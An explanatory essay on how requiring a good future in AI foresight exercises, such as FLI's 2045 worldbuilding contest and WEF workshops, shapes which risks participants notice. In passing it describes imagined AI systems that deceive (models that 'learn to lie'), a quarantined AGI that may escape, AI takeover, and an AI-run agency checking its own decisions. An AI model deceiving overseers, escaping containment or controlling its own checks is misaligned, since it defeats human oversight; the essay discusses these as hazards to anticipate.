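# How Requiring Optimism in Foresight Exercises Changes Which AI Risks Get Noticed

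## Foresight exercises that require a good future

A foresight exercise is a structured session in which people describe possible futures to inform decisions they face now. Governments, companies and charities run these sessions, which usually produce a few written scenarios, a timeline or a list of actions. The aim is mostly not prediction. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide for British policymakers from the Government Office for Science, contrasts this work with forecasting, which projects past trends forward using models that become less reliable over long periods because the system behind the trends changes too.

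*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a much-cited survey of the field, sorts scenario studies by whether they address what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* fits mainly in the second group, since its users build several scenarios and stress-test their strategies. Horizon scanning also fits there. The Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) defines it as a systematic search for threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities. People who want to reach a target start by picking a future they would like, then ask how the world got there.

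Some foresight exercises have a positive premise, a rule that the future under discussion has turned out well. When organisers also ask participants to accept the premise, build on it and not dispute it, the rule amounts to mandated optimism. Several recent exercises on artificial intelligence have used such rules, and it is not obvious that people can identify hazards well in a future they have agreed to call good. A hazard is a possible source of harm, whatever its probability, and hazard identification is the step of listing hazards before anyone judges how likely or how bad they are.

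Backcasting, one of two recurring methods, means starting from a described future and working back to the steps that led there. In *Walking together by asking questions*, Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026) trace it to the 1970s, when scientists and planners wanted an alternative to extrapolating trends. Early users looked for energy futures that didn't rely heavily on fossil fuels or nuclear power, and questioned whether energy use had to keep growing.

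Worldbuilding, the construction of a detailed, consistent fictional world, comes from novels and film. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, explains it with *Star Wars* in the institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In that world faster-than-light travel is easy and AI is apparently hard, and everything else has to be consistent with both. Foresight organisers use the technique to imagine the real future, and often combine it with backcasting.

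Suppose a health ministry invites twelve nurses, engineers, officials and patients to an afternoon session on AI in hospitals. The facilitator asks them to assume that it is 2040 and AI has made hospital care better for nearly everyone, and to work out how that happened. They describe a ward in 2040, then fill in a paper timeline backwards. A nurse writes that in 2031 a faulty update to the triage software sent home patients who needed surgery, and that the scandal led to an independent testing laboratory. An engineer thinks that by the mid-2030s the hospitals might depend so heavily on one supplier that no ministry could refuse its terms. She can't see how that could turn out well, so she concludes that it didn't happen and says nothing. The timeline the ministry receives includes the accident and the laboratory but not the dependence on one supplier.

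Real sessions can leave more room than this. The facilitation plan in the Government Office for Science's *Backcasting* (2024) lasts four and a half hours. Participants spend half an hour hearing about the preferred future, an hour on how it differs from the present and most of another hour on the timeline. At two hours and forty minutes, the group discusses barriers to the events it thinks it can at least partly control. For events outside its control, it considers what follows if they never happen. Finding that a desired future may be out of reach is also a valid result under the plan, so participants start from a positive premise but can still reject it at the end.

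### The organisers' case

The most common argument for requiring a good future is that there are already plenty of depictions of bad ones. The Future of Life Institute describes media depictions of the future as "overwhelmingly dystopian" on the page for its *Worldbuilding competition*. Aguirre adds that fictional dystopias so often grow out of failed utopias that people find it hard to imagine a good world without irony. In *The secret to designing a positive future with AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the business adviser Charles-Edouard Bouée make a similar complaint that writing on work and automation has plenty about painful transitions and less about a good outcome. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) extends the point to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, and says that almost no one has described what should come after it.

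The claim is plausible, though none of these writers offers a count. But it supports less than it may seem to, because many dystopias can exist without describing many hazards well. A film about a robot uprising, for example, is of little use to a hospital regulator.

Another argument for backcasting is that people planning forward tend to begin with current budgets and institutions and stop at whatever looks feasible. The Government Office for Science recommends backcasting to counter "present bias", by which it means preferring immediate gains to long-term ones. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, that backcasting helps people get past the constraints that stop them imagining a very different future. This could also help people notice hazards, since someone who cannot picture hospitals run largely by AI will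 miss the ways in which such hospitals could fail.

Another reason to imagine good futures is the need for a goal. Aguirre compares society to a parent. Parents imagine accidents to prevent them, but a parent who imagined nothing else would overlook the child's opportunities. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that avoiding catastrophe gives little direction because "not catastrophe" covers an enormous range of outcomes. It also argues that some people find constant talk of catastrophe paralysing rather than motivating.

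People will disagree about which future is good. Lempert and colleagues accept this but argue that working back from several desirable futures can still identify near-term policies compatible with many of them. Forethought is warier, because past utopias have often looked dystopian to later generations. It proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate condition from which society could still steer towards something excellent. One suggested feature of viatopia is very low catastrophic risk, so even this positive vision requires someone to have identified the possible catastrophes.

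Anna Yelizarova, Aguirre's colleague on the contest, makes the argument that bears most directly on hazards. She thinks hopeful futures are harder to imagine than bad ones because a detailed good world needs answers to the most pressing problems of the present. If she is right, requiring a good future should lead participants to discuss hazards, since they can't explain how a society kept AI under control without some idea of how it might have lost control.

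People may not actually do this work, however. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* reviews proposals for the world after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at every task) and finds that they tend to describe that world but skip the dangerous period before it. These are mostly written proposals rather than products of workshops, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a writer can describe a good future in some detail without answering Yelizarova's question.

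Officials who recommend these methods also have reservations. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns that optimism bias can affect people even when they work backwards, and advises them to explore a range of futures in a separate exercise first. The Government Office for Science tells facilitators of visioning, in which a group describes its ideal future, not to let perceived roadblocks limit participants. But to reach a shared vision, it suggests doing horizon scanning and a set of four scenarios before the visioning. Participants who follow that sequence look for threats before they describe an ideal future, a step that a stand-alone session with a positive premise lacks.

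### Four places where a hazard can drop out

A positive premise could change which hazards people think of, which ones they mention, which ones are recorded, and how much weight those get in the record. The engineer in the invented session thought of dependence on one supplier but didn't mention it, so her case concerns only what people say. Another participant, busy describing a pleasant ward, might never have thought of it. The premise could also bring hazards to mind, since being asked how the ward became so safe may be what reminded the nurse of triage software.

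Participants may think of a risk but not mention it, because objecting can seem to break the rules or be rude to people who are enjoying themselves. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop that began with desirable futures ten years ahead but deliberately did not seek consensus, because its organisers held that doing so suppresses minority views. This may help these participants speak up, but it doesn't help a group notice hazards that nobody has thought of.

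A hazard can also come up in conversation but be left out of the written record. If the facilitator had copied down "2031: independent testing laboratory" and left out the accident, the ministry would have learned about the solution but not the problem that prompted it. Readers may also underestimate a hazard that is written down. The triage failure appears on the timeline next to its remedy, so a reader could easily take it for a minor lesson, when a real failure might be expensive and slow to fix.

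A published workshop report shows only what was recorded, so it can't show whether participants failed to think of a missing risk or thought of it and kept quiet. To find out, a researcher would need something like private lists written before the discussion and a recording of the session to compare them with. Anonymous cards could help people who are holding back, but a group that never thought of the risk needs different questions or different members.

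### Fixing the end and fixing the path

Organisers also differ in whether they fix only how things stand on the final date (an end-state rule) or also constrain the years in between (a path rule). The Future of Life Institute's contest used both rules, asking for a 2045 that was not dystopian and ruling out major wars and other global catastrophes on the way. The end-state rule alone would have allowed a story in which a terrible pandemic in 2033 was followed by recovery and better public health, but the path rule excluded it.

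Under an end-state rule, a hazard can still appear as an obstacle that people overcame. Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet* describes a hopeful but troubled 2035, in which automation has disrupted knowledge work and access to AI's benefits is unjust. Participants name an obstacle or ethical tension, describe a "Major Crisis Overcome" and its solution, and say which part of their plan may be too idealistic. These prompts leave room for hazards, but the starting conditions also stipulate that AI remains a tool under human direction, which rules out a lasting loss of control.

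A workshop that the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit, held in February 2023 produced similar results. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) summarises six hopeful scenarios from it. In one, people face challenges over privacy and the concentration of power over AI. In another, they had to overcome the "massive challenges" of climate change and corporate centralisation of AI. But in the scenario titled "Good Singularity", technology advances in line with human values without any obstacle to that alignment. Each summary is a page or less, and participants may well have discussed more than the organisers printed. Even so, the contrast is suggestive, because hazards that a society could survive appear as difficulties, while AI with the wrong goals never arises as a problem.

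A hazard can also appear in an optimistic scenario as a disaster that people averted, depending on what the organisers ask. In *Timeline to 2045*, the blogger dw2 (2022) answered the contest's question about how his world had kept AGI safe and controlled. His answer began with a global safety project that he called among the most challenging in history. No takeover happens in his timeline, but his answer centres on the danger of one.

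### The arithmetic of a good ending

Part of the effect is pure logic. Let h stand for a hazard occurring and G for "the future is good". Bayes' rule gives the probability of the hazard once someone accepts the premise:

P(h|G) = P(h) × P(G|h) / P(G)

Here P(h) is the probability of the hazard before assuming a good future, P(G|h) is the probability that the future is still good if the hazard occurs, and P(G) is the overall probability of a good future. Suppose P(G) is 0.4. All numbers in this example are invented.

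| Hazard | Before the premise | Chance of a good future if it occurs | Given a good future | Given a future that is not good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Lasting concentration of power | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Large-scale job loss | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

For job loss, the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.60 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75 because, on these numbers, a good future is more likely with job loss than without it. This may be because AI capable of making the world much richer can also do most people's jobs. In general, a hazard becomes more probable under the premise when P(G|h) is above P(G), and less probable when it is below. Job loss starts out twice as likely as concentrated power and ends up five times as likely, while takeover disappears.

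The result in this example follows from taking the premise literally, even if no participant is naive or timid. The effect is strongest for the worst hazards, because no good future can follow them. The participants have no reason to change their view of the real world, where the chance of takeover is still 0.10. But a reader would be mistaken to treat the hazards in the workshop's good future as a list of the hazards ahead. The last column shows what that reader would miss, and it is closer to what people look for in a premortem, where they assume that a plan has already failed and list the reasons.

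A path rule lowers the probability of some risks more than an end-state rule does. Suppose a major war has a prior probability of 0.20 and a 0.3 chance of being followed by a good future. An end-state rule lowers the war's probability to 0.15, so it is still reasonable to include on a timeline. A rule of "no major wars on the way" lowers it to 0, and also lowers the probability of any hazard that would mostly arrive through war.

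All of this concerns harms that occur. Near misses have their own probability, and a good future may contain many of them. A group that works out what went wrong on the way to a good 2045 cannot logically include an AI takeover. If the facilitator asks instead how people prevented a takeover, the group can discuss it and still assume a good future.

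## The Future of Life Institute's imagined worlds of 2045

The Future of Life Institute has run two exercises about a good 2045. The organisers of the Augmented Intelligence Summit, held in California in March 2019, wrote the good world themselves and invited participants to fill in the details. For the 2022 worldbuilding contest, the organisers supplied only seven short rules and left entrants to explain how the world had avoided disaster.

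### Earth 2045

Participants in the summit could prepare by reading an eight-page handout, the Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045*. In the world it describes, people have built AGI but have taken care not to create individual agents far more intelligent than humans. Their most powerful systems are "comprehensive AI services", made up of many modules that human operators or other modules can call on as tools. Three such systems, one each for the American, European and Chinese spheres of influence, keep the world stable. They have a monopoly on nuclear weapons and stop anyone from developing a rival superintelligence.

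In this imagined 2045, the world economy has grown tenfold since 2019, and inequality has fallen because AI companies agreed to give away profits above a very high threshold. Most of the world decarbonised by 2035. Even very poor people can have an AI assistant that must by law act in their interest.

The organisers add that "all is not rosy". Automation has caused massive social problems. The American and European blocs regard China as a full surveillance state, and relations with it are tense. Species loss has been extreme. Attackers using AI have caused disruption and deaths around the world.

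So the premise left participants plenty of hazards to discuss, but it treated loss of control as a solved problem. The handout's glossary gives one motive for the modular design: to prevent a single opaque intelligence from developing drives that conflict with human goals. That hazard appears only as the reason for a remedy that already works. Yet by the organisers' own definitions, each of the three systems is a superintelligence, able to out-think all of human society as it was in 2019. The handout does not explain how people learned to control such systems.

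The timeline in the handout is rosier than the text. It runs from 2021 to 2044 and consists of laws, technical standards, treaties, new institutions and company milestones. It includes none of the deadly attacks and no wave of job losses. The organisers called the timeline extremely incomplete and left five of the years blank for participants to fill in, so participants may have added some of these events later.

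On the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Augmented Intelligence Summit*, the organisers argued that mentally committing to one version of the future could improve people's ability to "identify important variables". They described the summit as an experiment, but its hypothesis was that a mixed group could develop a shared, realistic and positive vision, and the plan had no comparison group working without such a vision. The summit therefore couldn't have tested the claim about variables, which is the one relevant to whether people notice hazards.

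### Attacking the world after building it

Gronlund (2019) lists the sessions in *AIS Program*. On Thursday evening, groups of five to seven invented a character and described a day in that person's life. On Friday morning, about fifteen groups each took one part of society, such as healthcare or democratic processes, and worked out what systems it would need. After lunch, they combined their results into one description and one timeline.

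The next session was an hour and a half of "Red Teaming/Blue Teaming", in which red teams were to attack Earth 2045 and blue teams were to defend it. Allison Duettmann and Lou Viquerat of the Foresight Institute led the session, and an earlier agenda had listed it as a war game in several rounds. On Saturday participants played groups pursuing goals inside Earth 2045, then formed teams to work on real projects, which they presented on Sunday.

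The order seems sensible. By Friday afternoon participants knew the world well enough to attack it in detail, and they had not yet chosen their projects, so a weakness that a red team found could still have influenced what they worked on. But a group may go easy on its own creation after spending a day making it attractive.

It isn't possible to tell which of these happened, because the programme and the summit page both date from before the event. The summit ran under the Chatham House Rule, which would have allowed a later account of what the red teams found, since it lets participants use what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. The organisers later reported that several of the institute's policy initiatives had begun at the summit, which is some evidence that the exercise was useful, though not that it uncovered hazards.

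### The rules of the 2022 contest

The contest left the explaining to the entrants. The Future of Life Institute announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum with seven ground rules. Some rules fix the end state, some fix the path to it, and one fixes both.

| Ground rule | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| The year is 2045 | End state |
| AGI has existed for at least five years | Path: it arrives by 2040 and people survive it |
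| Technology is advancing fast and AI is transforming one sector after another | End state |
| The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power | Both |
| India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players | End state |
| There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes | Path |
| The world is not dystopian and its future looks bright | End state |

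Aguirre said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that the rules kept geopolitics close to its present state so that AI would be the one big change. He admitted to some tension between the power of AGI and a world that still looked familiar. He said entrants had to resolve this tension, including by explaining how people had kept control of AGI. An addition to the announcement similarly describes the rules as a way to shift attention to how the world might avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets in power.

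Each entry had four parts. The first was a timeline with at least two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045. Entrants also wrote two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words about a day in 2045, made a piece of art, music or video, and answered fourteen questions. The first question was how their world had kept AGI "safe and controlled", and another was how it had avoided arms races and wars.

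Entrants had to report some bad news, such as which human rights the United States respected less in 2045 than in 2022. But they did not have to identify the least likely assumption in their story or describe a disaster that people had narrowly averted. The answer on AGI safety had a limit of 250 words, the same as the answer on how people find fulfilment.

By the Future of Life Institute's count, 144 teams took part, with 352 members from 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists.

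### How four winning worlds kept AGI safe

*To Light*, by Mako Yass, a programmer and philosopher in Auckland, won first prize. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview about his world, he said he entered because other people had called the rules impossible to satisfy. He expects machine-learning systems to turn quite suddenly into agents with their own strategies, and he thinks people won't get a second try if they make a mistake.

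In Yass's solution, researchers learn to decode how an AI system stores its knowledge, then question it without its awareness. They might discover, for instance, that a new system expects humans to be extinct within fifty years of its release. Alarmed, governments and laboratories form a global alliance, which builds a safe AGI. Yass acknowledged that researchers would have to bypass the part of the system that communicates with people, and that this may be very hard if developers keep building on language models, which learn to lie before they learn to care about the truth. He also included a logistics AI that protects its own facilities, and people who refuse life-extending medicine and die.

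*Peace Through Prophecy* won a second prize for Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. In a post on the finalists, Wagner explained that governments in this world first learn to make better decisions by using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and liquid democracy, in which voters can delegate their votes. Countries that adopt these reforms grow faster, and others copy them. These more capable governments then recognise the threat from misaligned AI and agree on a plan for developing AI safely.

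Their timeline also includes a war. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says in its notes on the winning worlds that American and Chinese military AI systems fall into a feedback loop, a few ships sink, and a global agreement on misalignment follows. The episode page for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) raises the question of whether governments will need an AI-driven war before they take the dangers seriously. A rule against major wars did not stop this team from describing how one might begin, but it did require the fighting to stop early.

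Another second prize went to seven researchers at the University of Cambridge, several of them from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In their world, *Core Central*, one enormous AGI coordinates thousands of human institutions through local branches, and people deal with it through friendly "Avatars". CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) credits the safe outcome mainly to a vast increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s. It also mentions a United Nations agency that makes sure the system respects values from around the world.

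More funding is a reason to expect progress, but it doesn't explain what the researchers discovered. The agency is also a problem, because an AI system founded it and some of its officers are Avatars, which receive instructions from the system whose decisions they are supposed to check. The summary presents this as a safeguard, but an independent reviewer would probably list it as a hazard.

The team did think about other dangers. John Burden, one of its members, told the Future of Life Institute that two AGIs with slightly different values might come into conflict and leave humanity caught between them, even if both meant well. He accepted that a centralised world risked totalitarianism. The team's imagined world also has international standoffs involving autonomous weapons.

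*Hall of Mirrors*, which won a third prize, is the gloomiest of the four. Its main author is Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. The only AGI in his world, Siren, is held under heavy quarantine at Google DeepMind because letting it have more than a tiny effect would end the world almost at once. It may still escape. Less general AI systems do nearly everything else, and they trap people in such separate media bubbles that people can't agree on what is real. Most people have a negative net worth, and the dollar has collapsed.

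Vassar was also the most open about how unlikely his world was. He told the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* series that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop even as fast as it does in his story with people careful enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. He actually expected AGI to come more slowly and humanity to survive for that reason. He also put the chance that his imagined system would collapse well before 2045 at more than 70 per cent, perhaps more than 80.

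The interviewer thought that AI development in *Hall of Mirrors* was perhaps the slowest and most restricted among the winners. If Vassar was right, most of the other winning worlds were more contrived than his. He said he had assumed several pieces of good luck but tried to avoid any with a probability below about 10 per cent. A world built this way could still be very unlikely, since three independent pieces of luck at 30 per cent each have less than a 3 per cent chance of all happening.

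### The argument over the rules

Some entrants liked the rules, and dw2 called them "attractive". Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum were more critical, and much of their argument was about the pace of change. One commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and after that a singularity, meaning change too fast and deep to foresee. On that view, a story isn't plausible if AI is still spreading through the economy sector by sector five years after AGI arrives.

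Another commenter replied that a slow transition could satisfy the rule. In this scenario, the world economy doubles over eight years, growing about 9 per cent a year on average, before it ever doubles over two. If "AGI" refers to the technology that exists halfway through the eight-year doubling, four years of that doubling remain, followed by the two-year doubling. That leaves at least six years before the singularity. A commenter called Czynski answered that even this slower transition would cause major geopolitical disruption, which the rules excluded.

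Czynski also objected to the contest's aims. In Czynski's view, a truly good future would frighten people today, much as the present would have shocked Benjamin Franklin, so a story about a future that is both good and familiar is misleading. Czynski argued that using such stories to inspire policy would do harm, and advised entrants to break the rules.

One of the organisers replied that the rules were meant to produce a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting", varying one thing at a time, rather than to predict the most probable future. He cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which then gave roughly a 20 per cent chance of a gap of more than five years between AGI and superintelligence. He added that later contests could try more radical assumptions.

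Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, did not object to requiring a good future, but he worried about how entrants would get there. Whether the future goes well depends partly on facts that nobody can change, such as how difficult alignment is or how fast AI improves once it reaches human level. He thought entrants who needed a happy ending would make the most convenient assumptions about these facts, which he called playing on "easy mode".

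Kokotajlo compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. They would have imagined a less infectious virus and more effective masks. A government that planned around those stories might have chosen lockdowns strict enough to hurt the economy but too weak to control the disease. He suggested telling entrants to start from a realistic situation and then describe actions that improve it. The actions could be extremely difficult, because people can still aim for them. The organiser agreed that stories about agency were more useful than stories about luck and said the institute would consider changing the rules.

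Wagner defended the contest before he entered it. He argued that even if he thought AGI had a 70 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, he could still honestly write about the other 30 per cent. He compared this to a start-up's plan to build a private rocket, then a reusable one, and eventually to colonise Mars. Such a plan is improbable and very specific, but it gives people something to work towards. He accepted Kokotajlo's point, though, and expected some entrants to dismiss the problem by writing that alignment had turned out to be surprisingly easy. He also proposed a second contest about how everything could go wrong.

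### Did entrants face the hard step?

Wagner later returned to the discussion as a finalist and said he was surprised by how pessimistic many of the stories he had read were. They were full of overbearing corporations and climate crisis. But they were mostly not pessimistic about alignment, and he thought many contestants did not realise it was a difficult problem.

This is one reader's impression, and he was competing with the people he described, but it is the best available evidence on the question. It suggests that they included a great many bad parts in their worlds, contrary to the simplest worry about mandated optimism, that people who must describe a good world will leave the bad parts out. They gave too little attention to the hazard most likely to have prevented a good outcome, even though the first question on the form was about it.

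The rules may not be to blame for that, since a team that had never heard of the alignment problem would probably have missed it in a pessimistic contest too, or written about a robot army instead. The winners who handled it best mostly knew the subject beforehand. Vassar had run an AI safety organisation, and Yass had long been aware of the problem. To separate the effect of the rules from that of expertise, the organisers would have needed to give similar teams the same questions without requiring a good ending.

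Kokotajlo's test of whether an author has changed the facts or only the actions helps to sort the winning worlds. Yass's AI becomes dangerous suddenly, which is a harsher assumption than many people would make, but his world then depends on a convenient one, that people can reliably read what an AI knows. He described what has to work precisely enough that a researcher could investigate it. The Cambridge team's increase in funding is an action, but whether the money would be enough depends on how hard alignment is, and in their summary it simply succeeds. Wagner thought that his own team had made its world too easy mainly by making the adoption of prediction markets look "effortless and inevitable" when it was really a long shot. By Kokotajlo's standard that is the more forgivable fault, because people can still try a long shot.

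Having to explain a good outcome could lead entrants to identify the hard step, but they could also get past it by inventing a budget or a new institution. The entry form did little to prevent this, because a 250-word answer has room to name a solution but hardly any to explain how it might fail.

Several of the winners discussed how their imagined worlds might fail, but not in their entries. Wagner did so in a forum comment and Vassar in an interview recorded after the contest. Yass wrote an appendix that looked at his proposals in a "harsher light", as he described it in a comment on Wagner's post. One of the contest's stated purposes was to find policy ideas, and anyone at the institute who read only the entries for that purpose would have missed these doubts. An extra question on the entry form, about the assumption most likely to be wrong, might have collected them.

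Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since written a positive scenario along the lines he recommended. It proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the scenario, describes a story that begins with the world on course for a poorly controlled intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The United States then makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when they have a reason to. The optimism is therefore limited to one country's decisions, and its rivals remain a source of danger throughout. The group still has to judge how hard alignment is, since good decisions in Washington cannot change the difficulty.

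## The World Economic Forum's workshops on positive AI economies

Entrants in the Future of Life Institute's contest had to explain how people kept AGI under control. In April 2020, Stuart Russell and Charles-Edouard Bouée started a project on a different question, how people could live well once AI could do most of their jobs. They ran it through the Global AI Council of the World Economic Forum, the organisation best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. More than 150 experts took part in workshops and interviews, according to *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021). The World Economic Forum published the resulting six positive visions in *Positive AI Economic Futures* in November 2021.

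### Economists and novelists

Russell explained the idea on a World Economic Forum podcast. At a Davos dinner in 2015, several economists, including Nobel prize winners, had called technological unemployment the world's biggest economic problem. Economists had long believed they could prove such unemployment was impossible. Russell replied by imagining that everyone on Earth had a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. He thought nobody would then keep their job.

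He found the economists' remedies, such as private unemployment insurance, feeble. Science fiction offered worlds that people might want to live in, but economists told him the incentives in those worlds wouldn't work. He wanted to put economists and science fiction writers in a room together to get "imagination tempered by real economic understanding", but the pandemic moved the meetings online.

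Russell and Bouée started from the hypothesis that AI would eventually be able to do the great majority of what people now call work. They feared a comfortable world in which people lived like passengers on a cruise ship. In the economy they hoped for, people would keep valuable and meaningful roles, inequality would be small, and humanity would stay within planetary boundaries, the environmental limits for safe development. The organisers began with a fear about work and asked for a future without it, so participants were likely to discuss that fear and others close to it.

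The brief was also economic in other ways. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended up to $50,000 for a workshop to develop policies for future prosperity, although it filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. *Positive visions for the dawn of the AI era* (Haag and Abel, 2021) lists the questions that experts worked on, including what jobs might look like, how to distribute the wealth from AI, where states should act against monopolies and how to keep work meaningful. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the workshops also asked what challenges humanity would have to overcome to reach a positive future, which directly invited participants to name hazards. Interviews with 14 leading economists followed.

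### A workshop in five exercises

In late 2020 the organisers gave the technology writer Mike Masnick two weeks to design a workshop for about 90 people. Masnick and Randy Lubin, his regular partner on games, had already run a scenario session on the future of work and turned the results into an anthology of 14 stories. Masnick described the new workshop in Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop*.

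Masnick was uneasy about the premise because scenario planners normally start with driving forces and follow them wherever they lead. He warned that "you don't want to preset the end state". Doing so may lose the open brainstorming and surprises that make the method worthwhile. He had also learned from the earlier project that positive futures can be boring, because good stories need conflict. Part of his solution was to add problems to these futures, so some of the steps most useful for finding hazards were partly meant to keep the stories interesting.

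**Abundance and scarcity.** In a warm-up, groups listed what would become abundant in their future world and what would become scarce as a result. Masnick's model was the internet, which made information abundant and attention scarce. The exercise can reveal harms that come from AI working well. For example, if every child has a brilliant AI tutor, time with a patient adult may become rare. But Masnick valued scarcities mainly as a source of business models and jobs, so a group could easily record a harmful one as an opportunity. The exercise is also unlikely to bring up accidents or deliberate attacks, since neither is a side effect of abundance.

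Next, each group chose qualities of life that its society should optimise and proposed numbers to track them. It then presented this "dashboard" to another team, which looked for ways the optimising could go wrong. For example, if a group wanted people to feel connected and measured hours of conversation per week, the other team might point out that AI companions could raise that number by keeping lonely people talking all evening, while leaving them lonelier.

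Of the five exercises, this one comes closest to the technical problem of alignment. On the World Economic Forum podcast, Russell gave the example of a machine told to fix the acidification of the oceans. It might succeed with a chemical reaction that consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, because its objective did not mention oxygen. A team that attacks a dashboard is looking for the same kind of omission, but people run the dashboard and can change a measure once they see that it is poor. A team could find every flaw in the measures without asking whether anyone could still stop the system that was pursuing them.

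Masnick's critics were also criticising another team's work, whereas participants at the Augmented Intelligence Summit criticised a world they had spent the day building together.

Groups then told the story of the final hurdle to the positive future in four newspaper headlines. The first announced a major obstacle, the second a development that might overcome it, the third a setback in which some kind of resistance threatened the solution, and the fourth evidence that society had cleared the hurdle. Political hazards fit this format well. A group might write about companies that refuse to pay a tax on automation, or a reform that collapses after an election.

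The format requires half of the headlines to be bad news, which is more bad news than the Future of Life Institute's entry form required. But the last headline must be good, so a group can't include a hazard that leaves nobody able to recover. The format also treats resistance as something to overcome, although in a real dispute the people resisting may be the ones who have noticed what is wrong with the plan.

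The groups then described the institutions, organisations and social movements of their world. Halfway through, the facilitators announced that a huge earthquake had disrupted major infrastructure and left millions of people injured, trapped, missing or possibly dead. The groups had to work out how well the institutions they had invented would cope.

An earthquake can expose dependence on AI. If hospitals, deliveries and payments all run on it, someone has to ask what still works without electricity and who remembers how to do the job by hand. Russell has described a slower form of this dependence, in which people who let machines manage their civilisation lose the incentive to understand it or to teach their children how it works. But an earthquake comes from outside the AI system, so it tests resilience without giving a group any reason to suspect the AI itself. A faulty software update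 that stopped everyone's basic income on the same morning would have tested many of the same institutions and also made the group ask who could switch the system off.

Ruth Hickin of the World Economic Forum designed the last exercise, a role play. Each participant received a character from the future, thought about how that person would see the world, and then discussed in character what they owed society and whether they could find meaning in it. Role play is a good way to notice harms that don't show up in averages, such as a former lorry driver feeling useless in a rich society. But what it reveals depends heavily on the characters, and nobody speaks for a person ruined by the transition unless the organisers wrote that role.

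Each breakout group typed its answers into prepared slides, which recorded the criticisms of the dashboards and the responses to the earthquake along with the attractive parts. This helps preserve hazards that people mention but nobody would otherwise write down. But the organisers wanted the slides mainly as material for an XPRIZE Foundation film competition, and a film-maker needs one dramatic hurdle more than a long list of hazards.

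Masnick judged the event a striking success, based on participants' feedback and the inspiring worlds they produced. His Techdirt account doesn't include a tally of the hazards they raised, so it doesn't show whether his own warning came true. Groups could decide what a good future contained, which must have allowed some surprises, but the exercises left much less room for surprises that would have made the future bad.

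### Six visions and their obstacles

The published visions all included obstacles. *Positive AI Economic Futures* (Catenacci, 2022) gives the fullest summary, and The Innovator's *Positive AI Futures And How To Get There* adds details on four of them. The table combines these with the policies Russell and Susskind mention.

| Vision | What could stand in the way | Suggested policies |
|---|---|---|
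| Shared economic prosperity | Human skills lose value and a few billionaires own all the significant assets; countries fail to cooperate | A global tax regime, redistribution, better unemployment insurance |
| Realigned companies | Digital markets concentrate wealth and political power | New ownership structures, updated antitrust law |
| Flexible labour markets | The people most likely to lose their jobs are often the least able to take new ones | Retraining, stronger safety nets |
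| Human-centric AI | Taxes favour automation; developers can't easily tell which technologies will replace workers | Taxes that reward technology which complements workers |
| Fulfilling jobs | AI makes work worse through surveillance and aggressive targets | Stronger unions, workers on company boards |
| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | Life without work feels meaningless; some people get fewer meaningful activities than others | Universal basic income, perhaps with conditions such as education |

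These hazards are serious, and the report includes them despite the positive premise. Most concern distribution, purpose or the transition from one kind of economy to another.

Participants also disagreed about what they were aiming for. Russell and Susskind describe one camp that welcomed the end of traditional work and usually supported a universal basic income. The other camp considered such an income an admission of failure, because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. This second camp wanted people to earn a living from services that only humans can provide, or that customers prefer humans to provide, such as therapy, tutoring and life coaching. It therefore saw a risk in the future that the first camp wanted. The organisers published six visions and added that none was "unambiguously achievable or desirable", which kept visible a disagreement that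 a single agreed vision might have hidden.

The dispute was partly about status, which many people get from their jobs. Russell pointed out on the podcast that parents may pay a babysitter $5 an hour and an orthopaedic surgeon $5,000, even though they care enormously about their children. He explained that the surgeon knows how to fix a leg, while hardly anyone has studied how to improve another person's life. An economy of carers and tutors would first need that research, which he expected to take a long time.

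There may be less time than the organisers assumed. They cited a survey in which computer scientists gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger survey in 2023 put the date for a 50 per cent chance at 2047. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. Retraining looks like a reasonable answer to job losses spread over four decades, but a much weaker one if they happen within six years.

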